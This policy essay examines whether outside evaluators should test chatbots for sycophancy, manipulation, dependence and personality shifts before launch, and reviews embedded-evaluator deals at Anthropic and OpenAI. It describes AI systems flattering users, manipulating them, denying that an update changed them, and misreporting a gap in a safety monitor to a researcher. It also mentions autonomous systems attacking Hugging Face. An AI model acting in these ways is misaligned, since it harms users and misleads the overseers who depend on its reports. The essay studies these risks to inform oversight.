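# Should outside evaluators test AI chatbots for sycophancy, manipulation and personality changes before release?

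## What outside testing is and which harms it leaves out

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model, or a new version of one, before the public can use it. Chatbot companies do most of this testing themselves. For some major models, they also bring in outside evaluators, which are independent organisations, on terms they negotiate case by case. These evaluators look mostly for catastrophic risks: help with weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of control, where operators can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

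A chatbot can also harm ordinary users by flattering them into bad decisions, manipulating them, encouraging them to rely on it too heavily, or changing its manner overnight. These are character harms, named after a model's character, which is its stable dispositions in conversation, such as how honest, warm, deferential or pushy it is. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of who tests for what. A system card is the document in which a developer reports the tests it ran on a model at release. The list names two outside evaluators, the British government's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research. Their entries cover the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend, and how well people can monitor it. The list also includes tests of mental-health conversations and of answers to users under 18, but names no outside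 evaluator for them.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

A chatbot starts as a base model, a large neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A base model can continue a document in almost any voice, and post-training gives it a more settled manner. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first tunes the base model on good example responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal determines much of how the finished model behaves in conversation.

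Some of this tuning directly targets the model's character. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, write down traits they want. The model then generates questions that would bring out a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Interconnects' *Character training*, a newsletter article from early 2025, describes this method and calls character training more an art than careful data engineering. Almost no academic literature on the subject existed at the time.

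In 2025 OpenAI's internal tests began with automated question sets, chats between experienced staff and the model (which the company called "vibe checks"), and safety evaluations. They ended with an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Only some of these tests could stop a launch, and those focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because it flattered users. OpenAI then promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to its standard tests for future models.

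AI companies can keep changing a model after release. GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. The product name often stays the same. For example, OpenAI compared the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version from 3 October. The pace of updates has not slowed since. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates to its GPT-6 Luna model for October 2026 alone.

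A company can also change a chatbot's character without retraining the model, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the developer gives the model before any user's message. The edit takes minutes, and it was OpenAI's first fix in April 2025, before the full rollback. Any test result therefore describes one version of a model under one set of instructions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

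### Why tuning on approval breeds sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. The usual explanation is that it comes from how developers score responses. Nobody can grade millions of responses by hand, so developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. If these raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

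Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised account, tuning reweights every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the probabilities before tuning, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a user states a false belief and the untuned model agrees in 20% of its answers. If agreeing answers carry on average twice the weight $e^{\beta r}$ of correcting ones, the tuned model agrees a third of the time. At four times the weight, it agrees half the time. If the untuned model had agreed in only 1% of answers, doubling the weight would raise that to about 2%, so tuning has less effect on a model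 that rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with. If the reward favours correction instead, harder optimisation makes the model more truthful.

Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

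Researchers at Meta, itself a chatbot developer, have since found that raters like agreement less than this account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses from three collections of human comparisons for how far they validated the user. The share of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user had said something true, so agreeing was right. But when the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. In a collection from annotators in five countries, people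 chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often on such claims.

So it matters a good deal who does the rating and on what subject. The two papers are easier to reconcile than they look, because the average lean can be small even when the lean on a minority of prompts is strong, and tuning acts on the lean for each prompt, not on the average.

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human raters. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, and the company believes these clicks sometimes favoured agreeable answers. Personalisation can increase sycophancy without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot that remembers its user may well flatter more than the same model without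 memory.

### The four character harms

A man tells a chatbot that he is putting his redundancy pay into a food truck and has not looked into permits yet. The chatbot answers, "I love this. Most people never find the courage." This is sycophancy because the chatbot praised him when it should have asked about permits. The warmth is harmless in itself, and the praise might have been deserved if he had done his research.

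Manipulation is influencing what someone believes or does by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts it with persuasion, which can work through reasons a person can weigh. Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant whether she needs the extended warranty on a washing machine, and it replies, "Families like yours always regret skipping it, and this price ends at midnight," when there is no deadline. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, would count two possible harms here. The trick wrongs her even if she declines (process harm), and if it gets her to buy a warranty she doesn't need, she also loses money (outcome harm). A tester can look for the trick before launch, but the financial loss is harder to foresee.

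A chatbot can encourage dependence without tricking the user. Suppose a widower mentions that his daughter has invited him to lunch on Sunday but he would rather stay in and talk. "I'd like that," the chatbot replies. "I'm always here, and I never get tired of you." One such message is kind, but months of them can lead him to spend less time with his daughter. OpenAI tests for a version of this, which it calls emotional reliance and describes as unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

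A personality shift is a change in a model's character, from one version to the next, that users notice or that affects them. For example, a woman with a chronic illness has planned her mornings with the same chatbot for a year. After an update, she types "rough night, help me plan" and gets a numbered list instead of the usual joke and question about her sleep. When she asks what happened, the chatbot tells her that nothing has changed.

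Not every shift does harm. The Interconnects article describes a February 2025 change to GPT-4o as the biggest its author had felt between intermediate versions of a model. He liked the change but was shocked that OpenAI had documented almost none of it. Users can also dislike a shift without being harmed by it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's November 2026 model and quoted the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceding that there was more work to do on making the new models "nice to work with". A shift becomes a character harm when people who relied on the old manner lose it without warning, or when the new manner brings flattery or pressure.

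### How these differ from catastrophic risks

The most obvious difference is severity. A catastrophe could kill thousands of people at once, whereas a character harm usually means that one person loses some money or a friendship, or has a bad few months. The worst cases do end in death. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), drawing on *New York Times* reporting, describes a man with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who became romantically involved with ChatGPT and died after charging at police officers with a knife. A single case like this cannot show how much the chatbot contributed.

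Character harms, however, can reach anyone who uses the product, while a given catastrophe may never happen. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A fault that affected one in ten thousand of them would have reached 50,000 people.

Weapons assistance and cyberattacks also generally require a user who means harm, so a developer can train the model to refuse that person or close the account. Loss of control is the exception. Character harms can affect users who mean no harm and are often satisfied with the chatbot, and their positive ratings are then used in the next round of training. Brundage and colleagues put addiction to AI, emotional dependence and AI-related psychosis in a separate category, "emergent social phenomena", because they fit neither misuse nor unintended behaviour. They want auditors to cover this category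 alongside misuse and the theft of models.

A dangerous capability is present on release day, and evaluators can test for it directly. They can also spot a sycophantic answer in a single reply. But dependence and delusion may take weeks of conversation to develop, and testing for a personality change requires comparing the new version with the old one.

### Testing, auditing, certifying and blocking

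People who call for "independent audits" of chatbots can mean very different things. Engineers and regulators settled most of the vocabulary long ago for products such as pipes, toys and coffee pots. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) sets it out for the US standards agency NIST.

Testing determines a characteristic of a product by a specified procedure and produces data. A tester might report that a model endorsed a user's false belief in 12% of trials, without saying whether 12% is acceptable. An auditor examines records and other evidence to establish how far someone has met a set of requirements. At a chatbot company, an auditor would find out whether staff ran the sycophancy tests they promised, who read the results, and what happened next. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets specified requirements.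 Someone has to write those requirements first, which for sycophancy means choosing a pass mark.

AI researchers do not keep to these meanings. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean both evaluating a company's systems and practices and verifying its claims. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the word only for examinations of the technology and calls the wider exercise "assurance".

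None of these activities can by itself stop a product from going on sale. A law, a contract or a company's own rules must give someone that power. The United States combines testing with enforcement for children's products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing, backed by civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system. Inside AI companies, too, only some tests can block a launch. At OpenAI in 2025, some safety tests could do so, while tests for deception and hallucinations (confident false statements) were used mostly to track progress.

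The question is whether outside evaluators should test AI models for character harms before the public can use them, and what should follow from the results. One option is a pre-launch requirement, a rule that no model may reach consumers until outsiders have run these tests. The strictest version would also let someone hold back a model that does badly. The opposite option is to leave testing to the developers, who know their products best, and rely on monitoring after release, lawsuits and customers' freedom to leave. Narrower schemes fall between these two. Outsiders could test and publish but not block a release, or the requirement could cover only certain products, such as companion apps, or only a material change, one large enough that earlier results are no longer reliable evidence about the model.

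## What access outside evaluators have today

Until recently, developers often gave outside evaluators only the final checkpoint (the copy of a model saved at the end of training) shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was about to launch. At the time, OpenAI was working with the US and British governments' AI safety institutes and with private testers such as Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own.

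In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, whose staff work temporarily inside the developer's offices and systems. These staff can see far more than earlier testers did. But the developers still choose who comes in and what they look at, and almost all of the work concerns catastrophic risks.

### How evaluators got inside

Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model comes too late and misses important risks. A model that works against its makers could do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends heavily on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which a tester cannot learn by prompting the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

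Harms from a chatbot's character, such as sycophancy and manipulation, require users, so damage before release is hardly a concern. Evaluating the risk of these harms also depends heavily on knowing the company's procedures. A tester with access only to the model could have measured the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update but would not have known that the company had no launch test for it.

Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outsiders in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" in an essay quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. Amodei compared the role to that of supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman then promised the same kind of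 access at OpenAI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), his promise followed revelations that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to the US government. By Anthropic's account, companies promised in it to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can do this and still show an evaluator very little. OpenAI presents its own programme as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this claim plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

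### Six agreements at two companies

Anthropic first made a deal with the consulting firm Accenture, described in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, or attacking them to find weaknesses. In October, Anthropic opened its systems to METR on terms set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The METR team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. It has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

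OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models) and the nonprofit lab Transluce. Two of them have published their own accounts of the terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

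| Evaluator and host | Scale | Subject | Terms worth knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, from October 2026 | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Unpaid; Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication |
| Accenture at Anthropic | At least $1 billion expected from each company over five years | Red-teaming, alignment, safeguards | Anthropic pays directly |
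| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI may not seek a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals during training | Main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Unpaid; METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
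| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unpaid; no publishing on internal-only models |

Most of these follow a training run, a set of internal tests or a company's research over weeks or months, rather than testing a model before launch. METR had already worked this way in early 2026, when several developers gave it their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. It designed the exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not a model was about to be released. So embedded evaluators could be working at a company when its chatbot's personality changes and have no reason to examine the new version.

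Government testers work closer to releases. The British AI Security Institute helped test GPT-6 Astra and also works with Anthropic on the safety and security of Claude. In its 2025 survey reply, OpenAI said it gave early access to both the private labs and the US institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

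### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce's pilot is the best one to examine in detail because its terms are public and its subject is the closest to character harms. Transluce's staff are allowed to examine a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one that the company uses only internally. They can read each model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They can review selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe enough. They can also run some of their own tests.

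OpenAI approves each team member beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It has some reason to be careful about security. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to an API, the programming interface testers usually use to reach a model, and had later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

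OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes disputes first to a contact at the company, then can escalate them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee receives the full report, but OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the public version. Transluce controls the rest of the text and can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

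Suppose Transluce discovers that OpenAI's manipulation test misses a common pressure tactic, and that an unreleased model uses the tactic often. Transluce can tell OpenAI at once, and OpenAI's board committee will read the whole finding. It can also publish a criticism of the test, subject to redaction, but not what the unreleased model did. The announced terms give it no power to delay the model's launch, so users would depend on OpenAI or the committee to act.

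Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

The final report will document these working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. This makes it easier to compare evaluators' access. But documenting that an evaluator was refused access does not give them that access, and Anthropic said in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

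### Talking to employees

Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and critics' most concrete complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it restricts these conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

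Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

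That did not satisfy Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026. He had been its technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, and he called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz, who is less critical, welcomes credible evaluators doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to accept, but he also thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise. Both points seem right. An employee who needed permission to speak to most colleagues would not consider that ordinary access.

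METR has had more access at Anthropic. To assess how fast the company's research was accelerating, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

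OpenAI gives assessors access to resources such as model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires. The published list does not mention A/B tests or complaints from ChatGPT users, which evaluators of a chatbot's character would want because a personality shift would show up there first.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Companies give it free access and tokens, the units they use to bill for model use, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Transluce also takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and desks.

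Accenture's position is more awkward. Anthropic will pay for its work directly. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source of funding exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month after announcing the deal, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet that standard, since it is a very large firm and could survive losing this contract. But readers of its findings would want to know that it has an interest in keeping its fee and staying on good terms with a supplier.

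Goodfire's independence is also in question. OpenAI's researchers will use its work to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of its independence, but Goodfire is still in an odd position, evaluating a company that has tried to buy it.

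Gyges questions METR's independence even though METR is unpaid. He cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. He argues that accountants with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people, and he points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

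METR responds to such charges with a conflict-of-interest policy and a promise to report any conflict it cannot remove. Its published work also gives some evidence that it will contradict a company that can end its access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR still has no authority to keep its access, and if Anthropic withdrew it tomorrow, METR could do little more than complain in public.

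### Who can redact the findings

The first large test of the redaction terms came in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and did so for what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to tell readers this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

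METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report let it see how close AI was to doubling the speed of the company's research, which the public could not have known. The public version said that AI was speeding up the research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

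Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation and science, then asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) declined on the company's behalf on 4 December. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, arguing that commercial secrecy might justify not publishing the material but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

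Byrne has the stronger argument, at least on the reasons given so far. Concern about competitors is a reason to limit who sees a document, and a confidential reading would do that.

Redaction should be less of a problem for character harms. A competitor would learn little about how to build a better chatbot from a figure for how often one endorses a user's delusion. But an explanation of why it does so could involve reward signals and training data, which developers guard. An outside evaluator might therefore be free to publish that a new version flatters users more than the old one, but have to redact the cause.

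Delays in publishing findings could matter more. OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, and its protocols for embedded assessment include disclosure periods. Waiting to disclose a security hole protects users because publication would help attackers, but when a chatbot encourages dependence, people keep using it during the delay without knowing about the problem.

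Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to private access on more basic grounds. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. She therefore thinks the field needs evidence that everyone can examine before it can develop standards, and that a trusted evaluator's private judgment is a poor substitute.

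### Which harms the evaluators look for

OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants them to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether training rewards deception or evasion of restrictions. OpenAI also wants them to test whether its safeguards stop its models from helping with cyberattacks and biological threats, and how its agents behave around access controls.

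None of those requests is about how a chatbot treats its users. The review of safety cases could be stretched to cover that, because it includes public releases. If OpenAI claimed in a safety case that a new ChatGPT does not foster unhealthy attachment, an assessor could test the claim, but OpenAI decides which claims to make.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outsiders tested GPT-5 in 2025 on long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, subversion of oversight, planning laboratory work, and offensive hacking. The list does not include sycophancy or emotional reliance. The GPT-6 Astra system card, published a year later, also lists no outside testing for either. METR's model evaluations, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, all concern autonomous capabilities. METR tested several Chinese models without their makers' involvement.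 Outsiders could test released models for sycophancy in the same way, but only after the public already has the product.

Transluce's pilot is the partial exception. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. It also works on child safety, so it has relevant experience. But it will review the tests rather than the models themselves. "Manipulation" in an alignment test can also mean either a model misleading its developers or one pressuring a customer to buy a warranty, and it is unclear from the announcement which is meant. Accenture's alignment assessments at Anthropic could also cover sycophancy if the two companies chose to include it.

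The gap comes from the companies' safety frameworks, in which they commit to measuring certain dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI describes its outside evaluations as a supplement to the tests under its own framework, so a risk removed from the framework loses an obvious route to outside testing.

In 2024 OpenAI's risk framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. Even then, OpenAI kept its persuasion testing in-house. The outside work by METR and Apollo Research described in the *GPT-4o system card* concerned autonomous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It released the sycophantic GPT-4o update the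 same month. Keeping the category would probably not have stopped the update, because OpenAI's persuasion tests had measured whether the model could shift people's political opinions.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks under its safety framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that praises a man's plan to spend his redundancy pay on a food truck falls far below that threshold.

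## The case for testing character before a consumer launch

The most prominent demand for outsiders to examine chatbots for these harms came from 42 US Attorneys General (2025), the chief lawyers of their states and territories, who wrote to 13 companies on 9 December about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, as well as makers of companion apps such as Character Technologies, Replika and Nomi AI. Dave Sunday, Pennsylvania's Attorney General and one of four who led the effort, said in his office's press release, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, that companies must "ensure products are safe before going to market". California, where 11 of the 13 companies have their addresses, did not sign.

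The letter contains 16 demands. Companies should run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" for harmful outputs before offering a model to the public, and should commit to releasing the results before rollout. They should submit their models to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review. They should also let outsiders such as academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release, without retaliation, and publish the findings without the company's approval. A company that cannot control dangerous outputs should recall the product. Other demands include a permanent warning on the chat screen, direct notice to users who received harmful answers, and the separation of safety decisions from revenue decisions. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit.

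None of this would require outside evaluators to test a model before launch. The company runs the mandatory tests, and the audits have no set date. The company must allow outside evaluators to test the model, but it could comply even if none ever did. The attorneys general set no pass mark. They define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which would cover every ordinary factual error. They do not mention sudden changes of personality.

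The attorneys general treat a chatbot as a consumer product. State laws already require companies to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and protect children's privacy online. The attorneys general suspect that widespread sycophancy breaches these duties. They class it as a dark pattern, a design that impairs people's autonomy, and warn that a company could be liable for failing to prevent it in training and testing or to fix it after release. They add that some conversations may break criminal law, for example by encouraging a user to commit a crime. None of these duties requires a company to admit outside evaluators, and one that tested thoroughly in private and fixed what it found would meet most of them.

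Several of the attorneys general's demands are almost identical in wording to items on a list that three former federal consumer-protection officials published through Georgetown Law (2025) five weeks earlier. The officials wanted government agencies to conduct the audits or at least review them, while the attorneys general asked only for review. The attorneys general also demanded evaluation by outsiders before release, which was not on the officials' list.

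### Why users and markets may not correct the problem

The attorneys general say little about why testing has to come before launch and not soon after. The fuller argument starts with how many people are exposed and what kind of help they seek. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported talking to AI instead of people for serious conversations, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from it. A new version of a popular chatbot can reach many of these people within days.

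A fault that would reach 50,000 people if the company released the chatbot to everyone at once would reach about 500 if it started with 1% of users. Staged release is therefore a serious alternative to outside testing for faults that show up quickly. It does much less about users becoming dependent on the chatbot, because the company may finish the rollout long before anyone notices that, for example, a widower has stopped seeing his daughter.

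Trying a product or reading its label, the ways people usually protect themselves from bad products, don't work well against flattery. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disagreed with them. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, but they also came away more convinced that they were right. Participants often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". A user who tries two chatbots and keeps the one that seems better may well choose the more sycophantic one.

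Labels did little better when Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and the others saw one of three banners. The mildest disclosed only that the chatbot was AI. The strongest warned that it might validate users even when they were wrong, and that this harms relationships and well-being.

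The two explicit warnings lowered trust slightly, by between 0.11 and 0.18 of a standard deviation. Neither reliably made people less sure they were right or more willing to repair the dispute. The warnings may have had a small benefit, because the margin of error on how right people felt extends to about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the result still counts against the attorneys general's demand for a permanent on-screen warning. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers need to improve the model's behaviour itself.

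If users return to a chatbot that flatters them, a company that measures success by ratings and usage will see flattery as an improvement. Cheng and colleagues therefore think market forces alone are unlikely to fix this. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o fits their account. According to Georgetown Law, expert testers told OpenAI before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but the company released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

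OpenAI also withdrew the update after four days, so embarrassment has some effect. But it works best against flattery crude enough for users to share screenshots of, and subtler flattery may never cause a scandal. The evidence that flattery is profitable is also limited. Cheng and colleagues measured people's stated willingness to return after a single conversation, which falls far short of showing that flattery increases subscription revenue over a year, since a user whose food truck fails after a chatbot praised the idea may cancel.

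Brundage and colleagues add a reason for testing rules to cover every company. Careful developers pay for testing, while careless ones can make the same safety claims for less. Customers cannot tell the two apart, so the careful company gains no advantage from its spending. Independent audits let customers see the difference, and Brundage and colleagues want wide participation so that no company can get ahead by skipping them. The argument holds even if every developer would prefer a less flattering chatbot but fears losing users to a rival that keeps flattering.

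The last part of the argument is that some harm outlasts the faulty version. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in April 2025, it could not undo what users had already done on the new version's advice. One user reported that the update had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. The attorneys general list six deaths linked to chatbots in press reports or court filings, along with hospitalisations for psychosis. They do not tie any of the deaths to a particular release, so it is unclear how many testing before launch could have prevented.

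A recall can also cause harm. By the time a company withdraws a version, some users will have grown attached to it and will experience the withdrawal as a personality change. Catching the fault before launch spares them that. The argument about lasting harm is strong for a chatbot that confirms delusions or encourages self-harm, but weak for one that has become a little cold, since the company can usually restore the warmth with another update.

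### Flattering users and misleading overseers

Another argument for testing character applies even if no ordinary user is harmed. People who supervise advanced AI increasingly rely on models to check code, summarise experiments and report on their own work. Developers train those models partly on human approval. Approval and accuracy mostly go together when a person can check the answer, but when the work is too hard to check, a model may earn more approval with an answer that only looks right. Georgetown Law describes this concern by quoting research about models that "provide incorrect answers that appear correct to us".

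Suppose a safety researcher has spent a month building a monitor to catch misbehaving AI agents. She asks a model to look for gaps and mentions that she hopes to switch the monitor on tomorrow. The model finds a gap but tells her the design looks solid. This is the same failure as praising the food truck, except that the person it misleads is responsible for keeping other AI systems under control.

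The consumer debate took its definition of sycophancy from this concern. The attorneys general describe a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", including by exploiting quirks in human evaluators. Their wording closely follows an August 2025 brief from Georgetown Law, which linked the phrase to an essay on why aligning AI could be hard (Georgetown Law, 2025).

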